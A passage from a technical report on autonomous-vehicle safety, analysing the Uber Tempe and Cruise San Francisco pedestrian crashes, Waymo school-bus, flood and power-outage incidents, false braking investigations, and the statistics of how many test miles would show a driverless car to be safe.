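| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane beside the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Stationary and along that lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane beside the car's |
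| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The radar made the first detection, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph. All the later labels came from the lidar.

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains why the software detected the woman for more than five seconds without usefully predicting her path. The software predicted an object's path from the object's earlier positions and from the usual behaviour of objects with the same label. Whenever the label changed, it stopped using the earlier positions. Just after most changes, it treated the woman as stationary. If the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" lasted, it predicted that she would travel along her lane like other traffic, so neither prediction put her in front of the car.

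Her earlier positions would have shown that she was crossing. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, a person covers about 6 metres in the 4.4 seconds between when the software first detected her and when it recognised an emergency. But Uber had not programmed the software to expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from the movement of somebody it had continuously labelled a pedestrian, and it never labelled her as one.

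This event was foreseeable. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the company's operators told the NTSB that they occasionally encountered people crossing the road between junctions.

### The one-second wait

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around an object it had classified as stationary. At 1.2 seconds that plan no longer worked, and the software registered an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s² per second. The system then suppressed hard braking for one second while it checked the hazard and searched for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but the car did not alert her when the delay began.

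If the hazard remained after the wait, the system would brake up to its limits only if this could still prevent the collision. If not, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the severity of an impact. In Tempe, the wait ended 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to prevent the collision. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

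Uber told the NTSB that it had added the wait because false alarms might cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. That concern is understandable, because in the 18 months before the crash, Uber's cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say whether needless braking caused any of these, but frequent false stops would have added to the risk of rear-end collisions.

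The wait accounts for only part of the failure. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the wait began. Stopping from 43 mph at 7 m/s², the system's braking limit, takes about 27 metres, so the car could not have stopped in time. The system also limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car needed more than a second to reach 7 m/s². Had it started braking at once within both limits, it would still have reached the same point at roughly 31 to 35 mph. After the crash, Uber raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s² per second, which would have lowered that speed to about 22 mph if the car had braked at once. These estimates ignore the extra time that earlier braking would have given the woman to walk clear.

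A correct prediction would have helped far more. When the software first labelled her a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away. It could have stopped in about 42 metres, even within the original limits.

Uber later removed the wait, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and made the software keep an object's history when its label changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software identified the woman as a pedestrian at about 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, so this is weak evidence of how the change would work on a 45 mph road.

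### The disabled emergency brake and the distracted operator

The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but Uber disabled it whenever the automated driving system was in control. Uber and Volvo gave the NTSB two reasons: the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and could misinterpret each other's signals, and the brake module had no rule for choosing between braking commands from two systems. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system would have priority in which circumstances.

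Volvo simulated its emergency brake with 20 variations in the woman's walking speed and direction. Braking began 1.4 seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision in 17 of the 20 runs, because the slower car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, provided some independent support by recreating the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed, according to the NTSB.

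With the Volvo system off and hard braking suppressed, Uber relied on the operator in an emergency. She was streaming a video on her phone and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, including a five-second glance that ended about one second before impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

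The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It found that Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators contributed, as did Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and supervisors rarely reviewed the videos from inside the cars. Research cited in the report finds that people monitor automation less well when it seldom fails.

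Some details changed during the investigation. The NTSB's *Preliminary Report* put the first detection at about 6 seconds before impact, when the car was going 43 mph, and the need for emergency braking at 1.3 seconds. It also said, citing Uber, that emergency braking was "not enabled" while the computer was driving, which suggests that the car could never brake hard by itself. According to the final report, the car could brake at up to 7 m/s² after the one-second wait, but only if this would prevent the crash. The operator first told investigators that she had been watching the system's display, but records from the display and her phone later contradicted this.

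### A pedestrian thrown into the path of a robotaxi

On the night of 2 October 2023, an empty robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her. Cruise (2024) published two reviews it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent provided a technical analysis, which was partly redacted. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from both reviews and examines the engineering lessons, which were outside the scope of Quinn Emanuel's review.

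The pedestrian walked across the robotaxi's lane against the signal, then stopped in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. While she was in the robotaxi's lane, the robotaxi sped up by 8 mph because it predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. A human-driven Nissan then hit her at about 22 mph, 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. The robotaxi's forecasts had been consistent with a collision between the Nissan and the pedestrian, but its software checked only whether either of them might cross the robotaxi's path, not whether they might hit each other.

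The robotaxi's software stopped tracking the pedestrian steadily 2 seconds before the car hit her, and the car then sped up slightly. She landed about 6.5 metres in front of it 0.78 seconds before impact. The car sent its braking command about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph, only 0.5 mph below its peak speed. Although the software no longer had a reliable track of a pedestrian, it braked because it had detected an object in the road and treated any such object as a possible person.

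Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided hitting the woman by braking no later than 0.78 seconds before impact, when she landed in its lane. It also concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the system had reacted when the Nissan hit her. These findings are hard to reconcile, because the Nissan hit her about two seconds before the car's last chance to brake in time. A system that slowed down as soon as it detected a crash in the next lane would have had ample room to stop.

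Exponent's judgement that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her as well is more plausible, but the margin is small. Exponent assumed that drivers take 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night. By its braking calculation, a driver who noticed the Nissan's impact and reacted in 2 seconds would have stopped just in time. Koopman adds that makers of driverless cars often promise faster reactions than a human's, and this car did not brake particularly quickly for a computer.

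### Why it drove on with her underneath

The robotaxi stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting the pedestrian. It started moving again 0.05 seconds later and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

Two errors combined to cause this. Cruise's software chose its response to a crash partly by where the impact had occurred. It located the impact using the object's track from just before the collision, but the car's own body had largely hidden the pedestrian from the lidar at close range, so the software placed her in the wrong position and classified the crash as a side impact. After a side impact, it was programmed to pull over into the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but the stored map had the lane's edge wrong, so the software searched for another place to stop.

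Data from other sensors could have corrected the mistake. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. Her body resisted the car's movement and made a wheel spin. The mismatch in wheel speeds put the car into a fault mode that stopped it 8.8 seconds after the first impact, although the software still had not recognised that anyone was underneath. Without that stop, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

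Exponent said that an attentive human driver would have known there had been some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Cruise's remote staff could have looked, but the car was already pulling over when they connected, within five seconds of the impact. Koopman argues that the car should have needed their permission to move, since its recent data showed that it had probably hit a pedestrian and then lost track of her.

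He also notes that Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. The crash is therefore an example of the performance insufficiencies described earlier, in which a system works as built and still does the wrong thing. The manoeuvre that injured her further was meant to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition.

### What Cruise told the regulators

By the morning after the crash, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, but the company's representatives did not mention it in meetings that day with federal, state and city officials. They planned to play a 45-second video and let officials ask questions, but poor internet connections probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing the video clearly. Cruise showed journalists a shorter clip without the dragging. It also left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA, due one day and ten days after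 the crash.

On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because Cruise had not disclosed that the car moved again after the impact. The company's chief executive resigned. Cruise also dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

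In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their collision-response software so that a car would remain stationary after a crash like this one.

Quinn Emanuel found poor leadership at Cruise and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but no evidence that employees had set out to mislead them. It interviewed 88 current and former Cruise staff and contractors, but no regulators. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over its incomplete reports. That November, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 fine.

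Cruise's early reports left out the pull-over, which was what engineers at other companies most needed to know about. An outside reader would have learned only that a robotaxi had been unable to avoid someone thrown in front of it.

### Cars that brake for nothing

Needless braking, which Uber's engineers had feared, is a common complaint about cars with driver assistance. In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars after 354 drivers complained of sudden braking at motorway speeds. The agency knew of no crashes or injuries then. By May there were 758 complaints. Publicity about the investigation may account for some of the increase, since it prompts people to report events they would otherwise have ignored.

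NHTSA opened a similar investigation into Honda in the same month. It covered about 1.7 million cars and began with 278 complaints, six of which alleged crashes with minor injuries. In April 2024 the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a stage that can lead to a recall request, and widened it to about three million cars.

Tesla had already recalled 11,704 cars for false braking. In October 2021 a software update caused a communication error between two computers in some cars, which could trigger false collision warnings or sudden emergency braking. Tesla withdrew the update. The recall was for a specific fault, but the false braking reported in the complaints that led to the two investigations could have several causes, such as a shadow, a bridge or a lorry in the next lane.

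In April 2024, NHTSA issued a rule requiring automatic emergency braking on nearly all new cars and light trucks from September 2029. Cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph and must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. The rule also includes two tests for false braking. In one, the car drives over a steel plate in the road, and in the other it drives between two parked cars.

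The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, challenged the rule in court in January 2025. It had argued that meeting the 62 mph requirement would make cars brake much earlier than other drivers expect and cause rear-end crashes. This objection has some merit. At 62 mph, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² must start braking at least 1.7 seconds before it would reach a stationary vehicle, when a human driver might still be planning to steer around it. The rule's two tests for false braking also cover very few of the situations that could trigger it. However, the objection depends on cars not becoming much better at telling real hazards from false ones, and the rule gave manufacturers five years to improve them.

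### Different errors, similar rules

Each of these failures came from a rule that makes sense in other situations. It is sensible to wait a second before braking hard if the obstacle is probably a false detection, to pull over after a minor scrape in a busy lane, and to brake on weak evidence when missing a hazard would be far worse than stopping needlessly.

The two pedestrian crashes suggest that waiting does little harm when a car is already stopped. In Tempe, Uber's car travelled about 19 metres during its one-second wait, which made the delay dangerous. In San Francisco, Cruise's car was standing still but moved on almost instantly. Waiting ten seconds would have caused little more than a brief obstruction and would have given the remote staff time to look.

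Case reports like these are good evidence of how a system failed. The Tempe investigation showed that the software discarded the woman's tracking history each time it reclassified her, which no outside observer could have seen. But even this kind of evidence has gaps, because investigators depend on data from the companies. Exponent could not guarantee the accuracy of Cruise's data, and the public version of its analysis is heavily redacted. The claims that revised software or Volvo's automatic braking would have prevented the Tempe crash also come largely from the companies' own simulations.

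The reports cannot show how often a mechanism operates. Cruise estimated that a crash like the one in San Francisco, with a risk of serious injury, might recur once in 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had one after about five million miles, but a single crash is consistent with a wide range of rates, so it neither confirms nor refutes the estimate. Complaint counts cannot show the frequency either, because many drivers never complain and nobody records how many miles passed without a false stop.

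A crash report also cannot establish whether a braking rule did more harm than good overall. The NTSB documented one death in which Uber's suppression rule played a part. It did not report how often the same rule had kept a test car from braking hard unnecessarily, or how many of those stops would have caused a crash.

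## Unusual situations and deliberate interference on public roads

Much of what regulators have learned about robotaxis since 2025 comes from incidents in which nobody was hurt. Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses, continued towards flood water and entered closed motorway lanes, and hundreds stalled when San Francisco lost power. In most of these incidents, the cars detected what was in front of them, but the software or the company's staff then made the wrong decision.

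### Cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after media reports that a Waymo robotaxi had driven around a stopped school bus in Atlanta (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). According to Thubron's *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school*, the taxi crossed in front of the bus from its right side and then turned left around it while children were getting off.

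CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reported that by 5 December the school district in Austin, Texas, knew of 20 illegal passes and Atlanta's district knew of six. In one Austin case, according to a district letter described by The Robot Report, a student had just crossed in front of the taxi and was still in the road.

Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A long-standing feature kept the cars from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After that, the software could treat a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make it drive on to clear the way.

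Stopping for a school bus and keeping out of its way are both sensible rules, but a change to a third part of the software brought them into conflict. Engineers who tested either rule alone would probably have found nothing wrong.

Waymo updated the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. It said that no collision had occurred and that the cars' sensors could still detect pedestrians while passing a bus. That is some reassurance, but the law makes drivers wait because a child stepping out from in front of a bus is hidden from view, and braking may come too late.

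### A wrong answer from a remote worker

On the morning of 12 January 2026, after the fix, an unoccupied Waymo taxi came upon an Austin school bus picking up students. The taxi was the first vehicle to stop, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report. It then contacted remote assistance, whose staff advise the car but do not drive it. The car's prompt read, "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the taxi drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

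Five other vehicles also passed the bus, one of them following the taxi, so human drivers on that street did no better. But the taxi had initially made the right decision and reversed it because of one mistaken answer.

Treating the answer as evidence, and not as an order, would have been safer. Suppose the car was 95% sure that the signals were active, and that remote workers answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is still

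(0.95 × 0.02)/(0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 28%

Even a car that had been only 50% sure would be left with a 2% probability. If passing an active school bus is at least 99 times as bad as waiting needlessly for another minute, then under the braking rule given earlier, the car should stay where it is whenever the probability that the bus is active exceeds 1%. These error rates are invented, and Waymo has not published real ones. The car could ask a second worker, which would add a short delay.

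Remote assistance is usually described as a safeguard for situations that are difficult for the software. In this case, the worker's error had the same effect as the software defect that Waymo had just repaired. According to a School Bus Fleet article, a Senate investigation has since raised concerns about how companies use remote workers.

### Whether the recall worked

Waymo's fix did not end the incidents. The NTSB began investigating another Austin case from 25 March, Audacy reported in *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant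 improvements and received no citations since March.

Most of the school bus incidents NHTSA counted came after the software fix, but the weekly rate may still have fallen. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and roughly 23 weeks of school followed before the end of May. Even if the fix had halved the weekly rate, the later period would have produced more incidents. To calculate the change in rate, outsiders would need the number of incidents and the amount of driving near school buses, but NHTSA's filing marks the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

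Waymo's reply is also hard to assess. Schools close for much of the summer, and a citation requires somebody to record the offence and pursue it. The recalled software does not account for the January case, in which the car stopped and a person told it the wrong thing. Some of the later incidents may have had still other causes.

Koopman recounts in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo refused the Austin school district's request to keep its cars off the road when students were travelling to and from school. He asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to stop operating once it has proof that its software is breaking traffic law, and notes that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars. There is a good case for the district's request, because it covered a few predictable hours a day and five of the district's first 19 recorded incidents came after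 Waymo had assured it that software updates would solve the problem.

### How fast to drive past a school

Waymo defends its taxi in the Santa Monica collision by comparing impact speeds after an approach at 17 mph. The taxi's was under 6 mph, and a modelled human driver's was about 14 mph. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), however, the agency will examine whether the approach itself was appropriately cautious near a school at drop-off time, including whether the car kept to the posted speed limits.

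The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The nine-year-old had just got out of the last of five vehicles queueing at a stop sign. A queue of cars outside a school in the morning is a fairly strong sign that a child may get out of one of them.

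Waymo's own figures allow an estimate of how much a slower approach would have helped. In the braking formula applied to this crash earlier, the distance depends on the difference between the squares of the speeds before and after braking. For the taxi, that difference is 17² − 6² = 253, whose square root is 15.9, so it would have stopped completely within the same braking distance from any speed below about 16 mph. For the modelled human driver, the difference is 17² − 14² = 93, which gives a limit of just under 10 mph.

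A taxi that had held to 15 mph for another 40 feet would probably have stopped just short of the child, by less than half a metre if it braked at 7 metres per second squared. This estimate relies on Waymo's impact speeds. It also leaves out a benefit of driving slowly, since a slower car covers less ground before its brakes act.

### Floods, closed lanes and poor visibility

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo taxi came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company's interim remedy was to use weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high.

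Waymo narrowed the operational design domain on the day of the incident, pending a software fix. It acted after one event, whereas it had declined to keep its cars away from Austin's school runs after at least 19 events. The restriction depends on forecasts and maps, so it can miss a road flooded by a burst water main on a dry day.

Waymo cars driving into closed motorway lanes led to another recall, of 3,871 vehicles. In six events in April, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone or had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Seven cars running the same software can easily make the same mistake in one day, which seven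 human drivers would be unlikely to do. Waymo restricted motorway driving and began to resume it on 25 June, after a software update.

In May 2025, Waymo recalled about 1,200 vehicles because their older software could let them hit fixed barriers such as chains and gates at low speed.

Tesla's problem is closer to the camera weaknesses studied in laboratories. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Tesla cars after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The cars were using Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance function that, despite its name, required a human to watch the road. The crashes raise the questions of whether the cameras could still detect what was ahead and whether the car warned its driver when they could not.

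### Hundreds of cars waiting for an answer

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, as the law requires human drivers to do. They also sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars got through 7,000 dark signals, according to a company statement that Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) quotes. But as the evening went on, requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and cars waited at junctions.

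The best account of the effects is the city's filing with the state regulator, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). It cites Waymo's figures of 829 cars in the affected area and 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. In 96% of cases, the car eventually moved off without needing to be retrieved. According to the county's transport authority, SFCTA, staff or first responders had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times.

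One stalled taxi delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Firefighters arriving at the substation had to move another before more fire engines could get through. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 pm, but the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 pm.

A simple model shows how a system like this can cope for hours and then fail quickly. If N cars each drive for an average time Z between requests, and c workers each need a time s to answer one, then once all the workers are busy the average time from request to answer is about

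W = N·s/c − Z

Waymo told the city's supervisors that it has about 70 remote assistants, according to The Voice of San Francisco. If each request takes a minute to answer and each car drives for five minutes between requests, the workers can just keep up with 400 cars, and a car gets its answer in about a minute. With 829 cars, an answer takes almost seven minutes. The one-minute and five-minute figures are assumptions, the 829 cars were not all in the area at once, and the same workers may serve other cities. Whatever the exact figures, extra cars make little difference until the workers are fully occupied, after which each one lengthens the wait for all the others.

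Ordinary breakdowns are mostly independent, so they do not overload a fleet in this way. If each of 829 cars had a 1% chance of being stuck at a given moment, about eight would be stuck at once, and almost never more than 20. The power cut caused the same uncertainty in hundreds of cars on the same evening. It also disrupted mobile networks, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported, so some cars may have had trouble contacting anyone.

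Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. The distinction is useful, but the problem involved both management and system design. Management was responsible for staffing and the decision to keep operating. The system was designed so that a car at a dark junction would sometimes wait for a person, with no limit that kept the wait short. Waymo had also had some warning. During an emergency in June 2025, San Francisco's dispatchers called the same hotline five times without an effective response, and the company acted only after a text message from the mayor.

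Waymo has since updated its software so that cars cross dark junctions "more decisively", according to a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive. This should shorten the queue by reducing requests to remote workers. It also removes a check, so it is an improvement only if the software handles dark junctions well enough without help. The 7,000 successful crossings are encouraging, but Waymo has not said how many of them involved a remote worker.

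City officials worry most about an earthquake, when streets may have to carry fire engines one way and evacuees the other. They want the state to require robotaxi companies to write emergency plans and test them with local agencies. California has already passed a law that lets first responders order driverless cars to keep out of an emergency area. One supervisor contrasted the law's 30-second limit with the 50 minutes a dispatcher had spent on the phone.

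### Cones, crowds and fire

People have stopped robotaxis without using adversarial patterns. In July 2023 a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel began putting traffic cones on the bonnets of Waymo and Cruise cars to protest against the expansion of driverless services. A car with a cone on its bonnet stopped and did not move until someone removed the cone. In 2024 two men in the same city kept a Waymo taxi from moving by standing in front of it while they pestered the woman inside for her phone number.

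Other people have destroyed the cars. A crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown smashed the windows of an empty Waymo taxi and set it on fire in February 2024, and protesters in Los Angeles burned several more in June 2025.

The cone and the two men were effective because of rules that nobody would want to abolish. A car should not drive off with an unknown object on its bonnet or push through people. PlanFuzz, the search program described earlier, found planning faults that developers could try to correct by narrowing a margin, but no comparable correction exists for a car that stops for people in its path. A human driver can shout, sound the horn, reverse or persuade people that he might move, whereas a passenger in a driverless car depends on a remote worker to find a way out.

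Each obstruction also takes staff time. A remote worker can answer a question about a traffic signal in moments, but removing a cone requires someone on site. During the power cut, only about 4% of stoppages needed a visit, yet the city complained that its police and firefighters had become a roadside assistance service. Someone could deliberately create the same kind of overload, without deceiving any sensors, by causing many stoppages at once.

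### Has anyone used a laboratory attack on a real street?

None of the incidents above has been confirmed as a perception attack like those in the laboratory studies. In its recall filings, Waymo attributes the school-bus, flood and construction-zone failures to its own systems, and the NTSB records a remote worker's mistake in the January case in Austin. The people who used cones and fire acted openly.

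That evidence is weaker than it may appear, partly because such an attack would be hard to recognise. If a printed pattern hid a sign from one passing car and the attacker then took it down, the car's log would contain a missed detection much like any other, and an engineer might file it as an edge case. A needless stop caused by a false obstacle would be even less conspicuous, because federal rules require companies to report certain crashes and such a stop usually doesn't involve one.

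The companies hold most of the data and have reasons not to share it. According to the San Francisco Chronicle, as cited by The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo told a state regulator that the number of stoppages during the power cut was a trade secret, and a judge reprimanded it for this. Cruise did not disclose in its first reports that its car had dragged a pedestrian. A company that discovered a successful attack would also have a legitimate reason to stay silent, because publicity could lead others to copy the attack before engineers had a fix.

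Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody recognises a given attack and makes it public. The probability that no attack becomes public would then be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, for ten attacks and 0.5% for 50. On that assumption, an absence of reports would be good evidence against a widespread campaign but poor evidence against a few trials. It would be stronger evidence against attacks that cause serious crashes, because investigators examine the sensor data after those, as they did in Tempe.

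People probably interfere with autonomous vehicles in simple ways more because of their motives than because sophisticated attacks are difficult. A protester who wants to stop a taxi can do it with a cone, while a lidar attack takes specialised equipment and skill and may not work on the sensor in question. Attackers who wanted to injure somebody without being noticed would weigh these factors differently, so past vandalism is a poor guide to what they would try.

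## How many miles would prove a car safe

Incidents on public roads show how driverless cars fail, but not how often. The obvious way to measure the rate is to drive the cars a long way and count the crashes. Measuring the death rate this way takes an enormous amount of driving, because fatal crashes are rare. Traffic crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. A company that claims its cars are at least as safe as human drivers has to show that their death rate is no higher.

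In *Driving to safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, calculated how many miles it would take to prove a car safe. Researchers still use their figures for comparison.

### A clean record

Let λ be a car's death rate per mile. If every mile carries the same small risk, independently of the others, the chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − λ)ⁿ, which for a small λ is almost exactly e^(−λn). To rule out a rate of λ or worse with 95% confidence, the tester chooses n so that a car that bad would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

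e^(−λn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3/λ

To show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is below 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

The 95% confidence level means that a car with a death rate at least as high as that of human drivers would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that a car that passed is safe. Many cars safer than human drivers would also fail. A car with half the human death rate has only a 22% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, and one with a tenth of the human rate has a 74% chance.

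If somebody dies during the test, the tester cannot simply extend it until the car passes. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, warn that doing so makes a bad car more likely to pass. A test that allows one death from the start needs 435 million miles. If the tester plans for 275 million miles and extends the test to 435 million only after a death, a car with the same death rate as human drivers has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

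### Measuring the rate and beating human drivers

A clean record gives only an upper limit on the death rate. To measure the rate itself, the tester has to count deaths. A count of x deaths varies by chance with a standard deviation of about √x, so a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96√x on either side. As a fraction of the count, that is 1.96/√x. To bring it down to 20%, the tester needs

x = (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths

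At human drivers' fatality rate, it would take 8.8 billion miles for 96 deaths to occur, and the same hundred cars would need about 400 years to drive that far. Nobody would approve a trial likely to kill 96 people, so a measurement this precise could come only from cars already in service.

Showing that a car is better than human drivers takes longer still if the improvement is modest. The distance is

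n = λ_c·((z_α + z_β)/(λ_h − λ_c))²

where λ_h and λ_c are the death rates of human drivers and of the car. The value z_α = 1.645 sets a 5% chance of wrongly declaring the car better, and z_β = 0.842 sets an 80% chance of recognising a car that really is better. For a car with a death rate 20% below the human one, Kalra and Paddock get 11 billion miles. After 5 billion miles, such a car would have only an even chance of passing. For a 5% improvement the figure is 215 billion miles, because the difference between the two rates appears squared in the denominator.

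Larger improvements take fewer miles to demonstrate. A car that halved the death rate would need about 1.8 billion miles to show it. This figure comes from an exact calculation because the formula above is unreliable for small numbers of deaths.

The same formulas apply to injuries and crashes, which are far more common. The table gives the miles Kalra and Paddock calculated, with the human rate per 100 million miles in brackets.

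| Aim | Deaths (1.09) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule out a rate above the human one, with no events | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a 20% improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

All these figures treat the human death rate as fixed and exactly known, but it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. A car that was safer than human drivers in one decade might therefore not be in the next. Outsiders also often do not know n, the number of miles driven. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily and other companies do not, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* from IIHS, an American road-safety institute funded by insurers.

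### New software, new roads and shared faults

The formula for a clean record applies only if the car stays the same for all n miles. Suppose a fleet drives 250 million miles without a death on one version of its software and 25 million on the next. The total reaches the target, but the new version's miles rule out only death rates above 12 per 100 million miles, eleven times the human rate. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), test miles support a reliability claim only for the version that drove them, and every version needs some road testing.

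Discarding all the old miles after each update seems too strict, since most updates presumably leave most of the car's behaviour unchanged. But it is hard to know which updates do. Miles driven on Waymo's earlier software could not have revealed the school-bus defect, because the August 2025 update introduced it.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) argue in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that a death during testing would require the company to redesign the car, and the redesign could make the data on deaths obsolete. A tester might therefore never collect 96 deaths from a single version, even with unlimited time.

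A change of place or season has a similar effect. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, treat driving as a series of scenarios that occur with different frequencies. The failure rate per scenario is then

λ = Σ P(s)·f(s)

where P(s) is the share of driving that consists of scenario s, and f(s) is the probability that the car fails in it. In their example, adverse scenarios make up 14% of a city's driving in autumn and winter and 9% in spring and summer. If a car failed 20 times as often in adverse scenarios as in others, its failure rate would be 35% higher in the colder months, with the same software on the same streets. A new city could change the frequencies much more and add scenarios that the car has never met.

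Their method lets an assessor reuse some of the old evidence. The assessor states how confident he is that the new conditions are no more dangerous than the old ones, and the method calculates the lowest final confidence consistent with that belief. In their example, with 90% confidence, 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the colder months replace only about 120 from the warmer ones, and adding more old evidence helps little. The example is a favourable case because it moves from harder conditions to easier ones. It also keeps the software fixed, and the researchers leave software updates to later work.

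The formula also assumes that failures are independent. Cars that run the same software can share a fault, as when the seven Waymo cars entered a closed motorway lane on the same day. If failures come in groups of m, a rate of λ failures per mile means only λ/m groups per mile. The chance of no failures in n miles becomes e^(−λn/m), so the test needs m times as many miles. With groups of four, the required distance rises from 275 million miles to 1.1 billion.

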